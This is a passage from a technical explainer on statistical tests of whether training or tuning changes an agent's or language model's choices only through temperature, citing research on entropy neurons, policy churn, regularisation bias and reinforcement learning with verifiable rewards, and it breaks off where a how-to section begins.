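Held-out predictions can also fail because the agent's temperature differs between states. Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent of this kind. It has one setting for randomness, $\omega$, which it uses in each state to compute a number between the average action value and the highest:

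$$\text{mm}_\omega(s) = \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left(\frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{\omega Q(s,a)}\right)$$

The agent then applies the softmax with whatever temperature makes its expected action value equal to this number. The table shows the effect of doubling $\omega$ in two states, each with two actions that end the task.

| Difference in action value | Log-odds at $\omega = 1$ | Log-odds at $\omega = 2$ | Factor |
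|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 2.36 | 1.48 |

Only the setting for randomness has changed, but no single factor fits both states. An auditor who knows the rule can correct for this. With two actions, the probability $p$ of the better one satisfies

$$p = \frac{1}{h}\ln\frac{1+e^h}{2}$$

where $h$ is $\omega$ times the difference in value. Solving for $h$ gives 1 and 4 before the change and 2 and 8 after it, so the factor is 2 in both states.

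In a small example from Asadi and Littman, the action values estimated by a learner using the ordinary softmax kept jumping between two different solutions, although the reward and the temperature stayed the same. Such a learner's choices can therefore fail a proportionality test when neither has changed.

Human choices may also have a temperature that varies by state. Busemeyer and Wang simulated choices between risky gambles with a model fitted to college students' choices. In that model, choices become noisier as payoffs become more variable. They then calibrated simpler models on 17 gambles with small and medium payoffs and used them to predict choices on 12 gambles with large payoffs. A six-parameter model with a fixed noise level fitted the first 17 gambles better than a two-parameter model whose noise depended on the payoffs. But it predicted the 12 new gambles much worse, with a lack-of-fit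 statistic of 74,216 compared with 272 for the two-parameter model.

An auditor can likewise use a formula that relates temperature to a measurable feature of the state, such as the variability of the payoffs. The formula adds one or two unknowns instead of one for every state, and it still gives predictions for states the auditor held out. But Hess and Rose's warning applies here too, since the feature may also influence what the agent prefers.

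## What goes wrong when neural networks are involved?

If an agent kept its action values in a table, training could change one entry without changing the others. A neural network computes its outputs in every state from the same parameters, so changing the output in one state usually changes it in others. Researchers discuss the consequences under the term *function approximation*, which covers two separate problems. When the agent is a network, training for a new reward also alters choices unrelated to it. When the auditor uses a network to estimate log-odds, the estimates contain errors that can look like a change in the agent. An auditor has only the first problem when reading exact probabilities from a language model, and only the second when fitting a network to a commuter's choices.

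### Training in one state changes choices in others

The last step of a language model multiplies a list of numbers that represents the text so far, its *features* $\phi$, by a matrix $W$ to get the scores. Suppose that the model picks action A in state $s$, earns a reward $r$, and training adjusts only $W$. The scores $z$ in any other state $s'$ then change by

$$\Delta z(s') = \eta\, r\,\langle \phi(s'),\phi(s)\rangle\,\big(e_A - P(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

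where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, the angle brackets measure how similar the two states' features are, and $e_A$ is 1 for action A and 0 for all others. The last bracket depends only on $s$, so the update pushes A up in $s'$ whatever the agent prefers there. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, proves that this part of the update always favours the rewarded token most, provided that the similarity is never negative. In two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the average similarity between different texts was 0.61 and 0.66, on a scale where 1 means that the features point in the same direction.

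The table shows the effect when training raises the log-odds of A over B by 1 in one state, and two other states have features of the same length and a similarity of 0.6.

| State | Old log-odds, A over B | New log-odds | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Untrained, prefers A | 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Untrained, prefers B | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

An auditor might want to estimate the common factor from states that the new reward doesn't concern, but here the reward has altered those states too. If the agent already preferred A in all of them, every log-odds would rise, much as if the temperature had fallen. (Training normally changes the features as well as $W$, which spreads the update less evenly.)

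Training can also enlarge all the scores together. If $W$ grows by 20% in every direction, all log-odds are multiplied by 1.2, exactly as in a pure temperature change. In Tomihari's experiment, $W$ approached its final value faster than any other part of the network. Tomihari also argues that rewarding a model for its own samples strengthens the preferences it already has, and found that models became more confident during training. This argument holds only if the rewards favour the tokens the model already prefers. If every token earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average.

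Penalties can also make an agent look less random. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which training a model away from one output moves probability mainly to the outputs that were already likely. For the agent whose log-odds of A and B over C are 2 and 1, a penalty on C with a step size of 1 raises those log-odds to 3.58 and 2.15. It also raises the log-odds of A over B from 1 to 1.42, although neither was penalized. If a Boltzmann-rational agent had simply come to dislike C, the log-odds of A over B would have stayed at 1. A proportionality test with enough data would correctly reject a pure temperature change, but an auditor who read the log-odds as preferences would wrongly conclude that A had become more valuable relative to B.

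### Churn and exploration

A network's choices can change a lot during training even when its goal and temperature stay the same. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn Atari games by estimating action values. A single training update, based on as few as 32 moves, changed which action the network rated highest in about 10% of all states. They asked more than 50 specialists how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the top-rated action in about 5% of states.

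These changes have little to do with the goal. Schaul and colleagues still saw them when they held the training data fixed, but saw far fewer when they trained only a linear model in place of the deep network. The changes were also less common when the best action was valued much more highly than the others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines such *churn* as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states outside the current training batch, and describes how churn in the action values and churn in the choices increase each other.

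Two snapshots of the same agent, taken a few updates apart, could fail a proportionality test because of churn, the change in an agent's choices that ordinary training updates cause. Before attributing a failure to a new goal, an auditor should compare it with the differences between snapshots from a period when nothing else changed. The evidence for churn comes from game-playing agents, so the auditor has to measure how large it is in a language model.

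The opposite mistake is to treat a change in randomness *during training* as a pure temperature change. Randomness affects which actions the agent tries, and therefore what it learns about them. A commuter who stops trying taxis won't discover that a new bus lane has made taxis faster, and will keep undervaluing them.

The common-factor prediction applies when someone changes the temperature of an agent that has finished learning. It needn't hold if the agent learns at the new temperature, because the way an agent explores can affect the action values it learns. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, the standard agent took a random action 1% of the time. Removing these random actions often made little difference, because churn made the agent try enough alternatives anyway. But performance collapsed in most games when the researchers also made the agent choose its moves with an older copy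 of the network, updated only every 120,000 frames. The agents had learned different action values even though the reward was the same throughout.

### Entropy neurons

Language models contain parts that work almost like a temperature setting. Before a typical model computes its scores, *layer normalisation* subtracts the mean from the final list of numbers $x$ and divides the result by its standard deviation $\sigma$. In simplified form, the scores are

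$$z = W\,\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. Some directions in $x$ have almost no effect on the scores, because $W$ nearly cancels them. An *entropy neuron* writes a large contribution in those directions. This doesn't favour any token, but it increases $\sigma$, so the rest of $x$ counts for less. If $\sigma$ rises by 25% and $c$ is zero, every log-odds is multiplied by $1/1.25 = 0.8$.

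Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium whose effect they called "quite similar to manually increasing the temperature". Raising its activation made the model's predictions much less certain but mostly preserved the ranking of tokens by probability. They also found a neuron with the opposite effect, and some cases where the first neuron reduced uncertainty, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated.

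Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* by *ablating* neurons, which here means fixing each one at its average value. They measured how much this changed the model's prediction error, then repeated the measurement while holding $\sigma$ constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding $\sigma$ constant made no significant difference to the effect of ablation. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect. The share of the effect that passed through $\sigma$ was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, so most of the effect in those two families is not temperature-like.

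Even an entropy neuron that affected only temperature would not scale log-odds by the same factor in every state, because its activity depends on the text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. During the repetition, the model became more confident and several entropy neurons changed their activity. When the researchers held one of these neurons at its average activity from the first reading, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. If training weakened this neuron, log-odds would grow a lot in repetitive text and little elsewhere. That change would fail the test for a single factor, although fitting a separate factor for each state could accommodate it.

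The constant $c$ also complicates the test in models that have one, such as GPT-2. It doesn't shrink when $\sigma$ rises, so the model, like the agents held near a reference policy, moves towards a fixed default pattern instead of equal shares.

Entropy neurons can also change which answer is most likely, which temperature can't do for a single token. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where a model's prompt conflicts with what it learned in training. Removing the entropy neurons made the models more likely to copy the prompt. In Phi-1.5, the total number of switches between answers from the prompt and answers from training was in the top 1% of results from removing other sets of neurons. The effect was small, though. Reported transition scores ranged from 2% to 6.2% across four models.

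### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered *token-frequency neurons*, which move a model's output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. When a model is uncertain, it tends to fall back on these frequencies. A token-frequency neuron adds to each score an amount proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency $f$, so it changes the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ by

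$$\ell'(a,b \mid s) = \ell(a,b \mid s) + g\,\ln\frac{f_a}{f_b}$$

where $g$ measures how strongly the neuron acts. This adds to the log-odds instead of multiplying them. If one token is 100 times as common as another and $g$ is 0.1, their log-odds change by 0.46. A model that was indifferent between them would now choose the common one 61% of the time, and an auditor might take this for a new preference when it is only a change in how the model handles uncertainty.

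The auditor can allow for this by estimating $g$ along with $k$, since token frequencies are often known or easy to approximate. This adds only one unknown if $g$ is the same in every state, but the neurons respond to the text, so a single $g$ will remove only part of their effect. The auditor can also compare tokens of about equal frequency, such as the letters of multiple-choice options, for which the added term is close to zero.

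A neuron that brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies can do so by making common tokens less likely, as one did in Pythia 410M. The model was apparently predicting common tokens more often than their frequency warranted.

### What happens without layer normalisation?

If entropy neurons work through $\sigma$, they should stop working when $\sigma$ can't vary. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in GPT-2 models, one layer at a time, and trained the models further to adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons reduced entropy by over 3% and changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. Ablating them in the version without layer normalisation changed neither. This confirms that the neurons depend on $\sigma$, at least in that model. In GPT-2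 XL, the largest of the family, the paper reports that ablation shifted confidence in the opposite direction.

The models without layer normalisation were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons only partly explained this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in a normally trained copy of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the version without normalisation, but its prediction error still differed by about 2%.

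As a control, Baroni and colleagues trained copies of the models further on the same text with layer normalisation intact. This also weakened the entropy neurons, an effect they attribute to their training settings. Further training can therefore accidentally alter a temperature-like mechanism even when nobody has set a new goal.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. It concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the models' confidence changes. However, it compared the neurons' weights and did not compare the effects of ablating them. Baroni and colleagues found that entropy neurons kept their characteristic weights even in models where they no longer had any effect, so similar weights don't prove that the neurons still have the same effect. An auditor would have to ablate them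 in both models to find out. All the ablation results above come from models that are small by the standards of 2026.

### When the auditor fits a network

An auditor with logs of ordinary use may see most states only once, and so can't estimate the choice probabilities in each state by counting. The usual solution is to train a network for each period to predict the agent's choice from the state, and take the log-odds from its predictions.

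Such networks normally need *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme outputs or large parameters that stops them from fitting chance patterns. The penalty pulls the estimated log-odds towards zero, most strongly when the log-odds are large or there are few data. Suppose the auditor estimates the log-odds $\ell$ in a two-action state by maximising the log-likelihood minus $2.5\,\ell^2$. The agent hasn't changed, but the old record has 1,000 choices per state and the new one has 100. The table assumes that the choices match their expected shares exactly.

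| True log-odds | Estimate from 1,000 choices | Estimate from 100 choices | Apparent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 2.01 | 0.60 |

The agent's choices seem to have become more random, and its strongest preference seems to have weakened the most.

Using equally long records removes the error only if the agent hasn't changed. If its temperature doubles and both records have 1,000 choices per state, the apparent factors are 0.50 in one state and 0.57 in the other. The second factor is too high because the penalty shrank that state's old log-odds of 4 more than its new log-odds of 2.

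A network that is too simple to distinguish some states can miss a real change. Suppose it treats two equally common kinds of state as one. The log-odds of A over B were 1 in both kinds, and are now 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other. The network's estimate would fall only from 1 to 0.94. Merging states also pools their data, so if the mix of states differs between the two records, the estimate can change even when the agent's choices in each state have not.

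The result also depends on when the auditor stops training. In an example from Schaul and colleagues, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its answer about ten times per image on average before settling. It therefore makes sense to train several networks from different random starting points and to distrust any departure that appears in only some of them.

### Splitting the data and correcting the bias

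The simplest precaution is *sample splitting*, which means training the network on some runs and testing for proportionality on others. This keeps the auditor from mistaking chance patterns in the training data for preferences. In *cross-fitting*, the auditor then swaps the two parts and repeats the process, so that all the data are used for both training and testing. Each run has to stay in one part, because choices within a run tend to resemble each other. Splitting doesn't remove shrinkage, however, since a network that underestimates strong preferences does so on new data too.

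*Debiased* estimators use the held-out choices to correct the network's average error. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, develop them for quantities that depend on an agent's unseen rewards. When the quantity is the average log-odds of $a$ over $b$ in a group of states, their general formula reduces to

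$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\ell(s_i) + \frac{1\{a_i = a\}}{\hat P(a \mid s_i)} - \frac{1\{a_i = b\}}{\hat P(b \mid s_i)}\right]$$

Here $\hat\ell$ and $\hat P$ are the network's estimates, and $1\{a_i = a\}$ is 1 if the agent chose $a$ in the $i$th held-out choice and 0 otherwise. If the network's probabilities are right, the last two terms cancel on average. If the network underestimates how often the agent chooses $a$, they raise the estimate on average.

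In the shrinkage example, this correction raises the apparent factor, on average, from 0.82 to 0.99 for the moderate preference and from 0.60 to 0.78 for the strong one. It fixes almost all of the error for the moderate preference but only part of it for the strong one, because it removes a larger share of a small error than of a large one.

The guarantees of van der Laan and colleagues therefore come with conditions:

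- The agent is a soft-optimal planner with a known discount factor. (An average of log-odds doesn't need this, but an inferred reward does.)
- Every action has a probability above some fixed positive minimum.
- The auditor fits the networks to separate runs, or uses cross-fitting.
- The error in the estimated log-probabilities shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so that it more than halves when the data increase sixteenfold.

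They also fix the temperature at 1, so the method, like the anchor-action method described earlier, expresses rewards in units of each period's own temperature.

In simulations with 10,000 runs, the correction reduced the bias in one estimated value from 0.082 to 0.014, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With fewer runs, the intervals for another quantity contained the true value as little as 90% of the time. These simulations used flexible curve-fitting methods, not deep networks, so they don't show that a deep network would meet the conditions.

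Estimated rewards can depend heavily on the discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues reanalysed data on American workers who fell ill in 1987, setting the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. At the start of an illness, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor was 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.90 and 0.86 with a discount factor of 0.99.

The method estimates averages, and van der Laan and colleagues don't test for a common factor. An auditor could build such a test by computing the corrected average log-odds for several groups of states in each period and applying the Wald test to these averages. If all log-odds are multiplied by $k$, so are their averages, as long as both periods' averages cover the same mix of states. But if a change raises some log-odds in a group and lowers others, the effects could cancel out in the average, so the auditor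 should choose groups in which a new goal would move the log-odds in the same direction.

### Refitting under the common-factor hypothesis

The likelihood-ratio test needs a different reference distribution when the auditor fits networks. Regularisation means that a network with a million parameters doesn't have a million free numbers in the usual sense, so the auditor can't look up a threshold in the chi-squared distribution. The auditor can simulate the p-value instead, as for sparse counts, but has to refit the networks to every simulated data set. This *bootstrap* has five steps:

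1. Fit one network to both records under the common-factor hypothesis. It gives the old log-odds $f(s)$, and the new ones must equal $k\,f(s)$.
2. Fit the two records with separate networks, and measure how much better these predict held-out choices.
3. Keep the recorded states, but replace the choices with random ones drawn from the common-factor fit.
4. Repeat both fits on the simulated choices, with the same penalties and training procedure, and measure the improvement again.
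5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of improvements at least as large as the real one, counting the real one among them.

If 12 of 199 simulated data sets show an improvement at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(12 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.065$. The simulated records have the same lengths as the real ones, so unequal shrinkage affects both similarly and no longer looks like evidence of a new goal.

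This protection is incomplete because the common-factor network has shrunk the preferences too. The simulated agent is therefore less decisive than the real one, so the simulation underestimates the shrinkage a decisive agent would cause. The auditor can repeat the bootstrap with a weaker penalty in step 1 to check whether the conclusion holds. If choices within a run are correlated, the simulation has to reproduce that correlation, since simulating independent choices would make the threshold too low.

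### Control runs

An auditor who can run the agent can measure the errors of the whole procedure directly. The first control changes only the temperature. The auditor keeps the agent's parameters fixed, records its choices in the same states at two known temperatures, and applies exactly the test planned for the real comparison. Each control record should be as long as its real counterpart. Since only the temperature differs, every rejection is a false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, ten or more rejections in 100 control runs would occur only about 3% of the time, so that many would mean the test rejects too often. The auditor can then use the 95th percentile of the control statistics as the new threshold and check it on fresh control runs.

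The second control changes only the reward, to find out how often the test misses a new goal. The auditor can add a known amount to the scores of one action in chosen states. This specifies the departure from a pure temperature change exactly, but it leaves out the side effects of training. The auditor should therefore also train some copies of the agent on a modified reward and others for equally long on the original reward. If the test rejects for 40 of 50 copies trained on the new reward and 30 of 50 trained on the old one, most of its apparent power comes from churn and other effects of further training.

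Control runs should cover several sizes of change, because a test that detects a large shift in reward may miss a small one. Changing the decoding temperature multiplies all log-odds by the same factor, so this control can't show how the test responds when the factor varies with the text. With an open model, the auditor can also ablate an entropy neuron to test that case.

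## Does training change a language model only in temperature?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a language model that can already solve some problems. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution of a maths problem, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Some researchers think this mostly *sharpens* the *base model* (the model before this training), making it more confident in what it already preferred. Others think the reward changes which steps the model prefers.

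If sharpening only lowered the temperature, it would multiply all log-odds by the same factor, greater than 1. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to that prediction, but none runs the formal proportionality test. They mostly compare accuracy, divergence or the ranking of tokens, and one fits a straight line to new log-odds against old. Even so, several results are hard to reconcile with a pure temperature change.

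### Two meanings of sharpening

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes sharpening as concentrating probability on outputs that are already plausible under the base model. Training that turns the second most likely token into the most likely one fits this description, but lowering the temperature never changes the order of tokens. Training could therefore be sharpening in this loose sense and still fail the proportionality test.

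They also separate a temperature change from a reward. Their formula is the one for an agent held near a reference policy, except that a sharpening factor $\alpha$ multiplies the reference log-odds, which here are the base model's. For two complete answers $y$ and $y'$, it gives

$$\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P'(y')} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y')} + \frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Ordinary penalised training has $\alpha = 1$. The table applies the formula to three solutions of one problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

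| | Correct solution 1 | Correct solution 2 | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Sharpening only ($\alpha = 2$) | 38.1% | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| Reward only ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$) | 70.5% | 17.6% | 11.9% |

Sharpening makes this model less accurate because its most likely solution is wrong. The reward makes both correct solutions more likely and keeps their probabilities in a ratio of 4 to 1.

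A reward has a similar effect on single tokens. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, use Bayes' rule to work out a model's next-token probabilities given that its answer will turn out to be correct. In terms of log-odds, their result is

$$\ell'(a,b \mid s) = \ell(a,b \mid s) + \ln\frac{f(a)}{f(b)}$$

where $f(a)$ is the chance of a correct answer after token $a$. If the model picks $a$ 60% of the time and $b$ 40% of the time, and these lead to correct answers in 20% and 50% of cases, the new shares are 37.5% and 62.5%. If both tokens succeed equally often, their log-odds don't change at all. A model that followed this formula would change a lot at the few positions where the choice of token matters and hardly at all elsewhere. Real training only approximates it.

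### Most positions barely change

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, looked for such a pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They compared the base model with two versions that other researchers had trained with verifiable rewards, using the DAPO and SimpleRL methods. Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. At each position in these solutions, Meng and colleagues computed the next-token probabilities of the base model and the trained model given the same prefix.

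They measured the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 0.69. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. A version of the model trained to imitate example answers differed from the base model at many more positions, so training doesn't always change so few positions.

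Sparsity doesn't rule out a temperature change. A temperature change multiplies the log-odds in every state by the same factor, but this hardly moves the probabilities where one token is nearly certain. The table shows some examples with two tokens.

| Change | Before | After | Factor for log-odds | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature halves | 99.9% / 0.1% | 99.9999% / 0.0001% | 2 | 0.0003 |
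| Temperature halves | 90% / 10% | 98.8% / 1.2% | 2 | 0.021 |
| Temperature halves | 60% / 40% | 69.2% / 30.8% | 2 | 0.005 |
| Preference reverses | 60% / 40% | 40% / 60% | −1 | 0.020 |

With two tokens, halving the temperature never gives a divergence above 0.024, but with many tokens it can. If one token has a probability of 30% and seventy others have 1% each, the divergence is 0.23. Meng and colleagues found that the positions with low divergence were mostly ones where the model was already confident, and a temperature change would be hard to see there too. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't rule out a temperature change.

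A small divergence also doesn't show that the log-odds stayed the same. In the first row of the table, the log-odds double from 6.9 to 13.8 with almost no divergence. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this measure can't distinguish a temperature change from a new preference, as the second and last rows show.

### The favourite token often changes

Changes of rank are better evidence, because a change of temperature can't alter which token is most probable. Meng and colleagues examined the positions where the divergence was above 0.1 and found that the trained models' top token differed from the base model's at about 70% of them. These changes were too large to be explained by near-ties. If two tokens simply swap probabilities, a divergence of 0.1 means that one falls from 72% to 28% while the other rises from 28% to 72%.

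DAPO also changed some positions where the base model was confident. If the most likely token has a probability of 95%, even lowering the temperature to zero gives a divergence of only 0.018, so lowering the temperature can't explain a large change there.

The same data support sharpening in the loose sense. At more than 80% of high-divergence positions under DAPO, and more than 90% under SimpleRL, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three. The base model had given that token a probability below 1% at only about 5% of these positions under DAPO and almost none under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues conclude that training mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible, but add that the rare exceptions may matter for reasoning. Both conclusions can hold even when the proportionality test fails.

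Large changes of favourite are rare, but they greatly affect accuracy. Fewer than 17% of positions under DAPO and 2% under SimpleRL had more than a near-zero divergence, so such changes can affect at most about 12% of positions under DAPO and 1.4% under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues let the base model write solutions to the AIME problems, but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or under 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. Conversely, inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level. The replacements mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. An auditor who accepted a common factor because it failed at only 2% of positions could therefore miss nearly all of the accuracy gained in training.

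*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest gains in log-probability were unlikely under both the base model and the trained model. A fall in temperature raises a token's probability only if minus the logarithm of that probability is below the entropy at that position. For a token at 5%, the entropy would have to exceed 3.0 nats, the entropy of 20 equally likely tokens. Gains by unlikely tokens are therefore usually evidence of something other than a lower temperature. But some of the pattern is arithmetic, because a token that starts at 50% can't gain more than 0.69 in log-probability, so the largest gains have to be among unlikely tokens.

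A training experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B but left out the least likely tokens, which together made up about 5% of the probability at each step, the model ended up substantially less accurate. If training had only sharpened existing preferences, leaving out those tokens should have had little effect on accuracy.

### Sharpening compared with rewards

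Mittal and colleagues compared the two explanations by training models with the same reinforcement-learning procedure but different goals. One goal was correct answers, and the other was answers as likely as possible under the base model. They also tested two ways of sharpening without training. *Power sampling* approximates the power distribution, and *beam search* looks for the single most likely answer.

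Sharpening did well on the fairly easy MATH-500 problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 58.3% of them with ordinary sampling, up to 65.8% with power sampling, 69.2% with beam search, and 66.9% after training for correct answers. Training for likely answers first raised accuracy to 63.5%, but accuracy fell to 19.6% by the end. Every additional token lowers the probability of a text, so the most likely texts tend to be very short. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of the text during training, final accuracy was 60.0%.

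The results were different on harder competition problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did worse with power sampling and beam search than with ordinary sampling, and it did best when trained for correct answers. This is good evidence that training with rewards does something that sharpening doesn't, at least for small models and mathematics. But Mittal and colleagues compared accuracy rather than log-odds, so they didn't test whether training multiplied the log-odds by a common factor. They also sharpened the distribution over complete answers, which differs from lowering the decoding temperature.

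### A line through new and old log-odds

The study closest to a proportionality test is about learning from examples, not from rewards. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate chat responses and compared it with the original model on 998 new examples, or about 281,000 positions. At each position they took the base model's ten most likely tokens, leaving out the one that came next in the example because training deliberately raises its probability. The comparison therefore covers only the preferences among the alternatives, which the training didn't target.

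They call a pair of tokens *inverted* if its order reversed. Ordinary fine-tuning inverted 15.4% of pairs. They also fitted a straight line through the origin to the 9.9 million pairs whose old log-odds were above 0.1. The line had an $R^2$ of 0.36, whereas a pure temperature change would give 1. About 51% of these log-odds became weaker and the rest stayed the same or became stronger, but a single factor would have to weaken or strengthen them all.

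The average ratio of new to old log-odds was 0.94, which on its own would look like a slight rise in temperature. But the individual ratios had a standard deviation of about 5.5. (Pairs with small old log-odds exaggerate this spread, because dividing by a small number gives extreme ratios.)

This failure of proportionality doesn't show that the model has a new goal. Wang and colleagues prove that if each position had its own independent scores, training on the next token would shrink the gaps between the other tokens' scores but never reverse their order. The inversions must therefore be a side effect of different texts sharing parameters, which occurs in neural networks generally.

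To limit this damage, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for weakening the base model's preferences. The penalty doesn't apply to strengthening, so multiplying all the log-odds by the same factor above 1 would not incur it. Training with this penalty came much closer to multiplying the log-odds by a common factor, with an average ratio of 1.24 and an $R^2$ of 0.90. Even so, it inverted 5.65% of pairs and weakened 23% of the preferences above 0.1.

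Wang and colleagues also tested whether multiplying a model's scores by a single number could explain the benefit of their penalty. They took a model fine-tuned with an older method, which keeps probabilities close to those of the base model, and multiplied its scores by 1.10 so that its average entropy matched that of their own model. This closed 48% of the gap between the two models in mathematics and 45% in coding, so the models differ in more than average entropy. Both models had been fine-tuned, so the factor of 1.10 does not measure how either differs from the base model.

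### Can a temperature undo or imitate training?

An older result seemed to support the temperature explanation. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model trained with human feedback was badly calibrated, but that setting its temperature to 2.5 for all their evaluations largely fixed this.

Training can change a model's individual preferences even when raising the temperature restores its calibration, because calibration is an average over many questions. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on each of ten yes-or-no questions and gets seven right. Training multiplies all the log-odds by 2.5, which raises 70% to 89%. It also reverses the favourite on two questions, one that the model used to get right and one that it used to get wrong. The trained model still gets seven right, so it is overconfident. A temperature of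 2.5 brings 89% back to 70% and restores perfect calibration, but the two preferences remain reversed.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) later tested more directly whether changing the temperature can reproduce the effect of training. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, they fine-tuned twelve models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. They then ran the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, on 36 prompts about kinds of distribution not in the training data. If fine-tuning had only changed the temperature, the original model's output at one of these settings should have been close to the fine-tuned model's.

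For most models, raising the temperature brought the numbers slightly closer to the requested distribution, but at a temperature of 3 fewer than 30% of the outputs were valid numbers. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, ten of the twelve models did worse than with either of their fine-tuning methods. For Qwen3-14B, the typical error was 0.133 with the best temperatures, and 0.097 and 0.116 with the two fine-tuning methods. The two exceptions were very small models, and one of them produced valid numbers less than 10% of the time at every temperature.

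Other results suggest that fine-tuning flattened the probabilities only in some situations. When asked for things like a random city, the original Qwen3-14B spread 90% of the probability over an average of 3.5 first tokens, while one of the fine-tuned versions spread it over 536. That version also predicted ordinary text slightly better than the original, although flattening all its predictions that strongly would normally make them much worse. The factor would then be close to zero for some prompts and close to 1 for others, whereas a change only in temperature would have the same factor for all prompts.

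Baldelli and colleagues trained their models specifically to choose differently, so it is not surprising that temperature can't explain the difference. The experiment shows that comparing a trained model with the original at many temperatures can detect a change that temperature can't explain, but it doesn't show what training with verifiable rewards does.

### Equal success is not equal log-odds

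The best evidence that training changes only temperature comes from Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many attempts. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never quite caught up with Polaris, however many attempts it had. When its attempts were spread across temperatures from 0 to 1.4, each model solved 27 problems, and 26 of these were the same.

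Coverage is a poor measure of log-odds. In 128 attempts, a model with a 2.3% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once 95% of the time. A model with a 90% chance will almost certainly solve it too, so both get full credit, although their log-odds of a correct answer are −3.7 and 2.2. When each model had only one attempt per problem, Polaris was clearly ahead.

The comparison also favoured Qwen3-4B, because it could use many temperatures while Polaris ran only at 1.4. Some of the gain from using many temperatures may be luck. In one case from Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If its true chance were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail every attempt at 0.9 about 14% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since increasing the attempts at one temperature from 1,024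 to 13,312 added no valid solutions.

The result shows that the base model could already produce most of the solutions that the trained model finds, but not that the trained model is the base model at another temperature. No single temperature reproduced the trained model's results, as one would have if training had changed only the temperature.

### How to run the test on existing models

Meng and colleagues computed the probabilities that the proportionality test needs, although they summarised them as divergences and ranks. Anyone with the base model and the trained model could run the test as follows:

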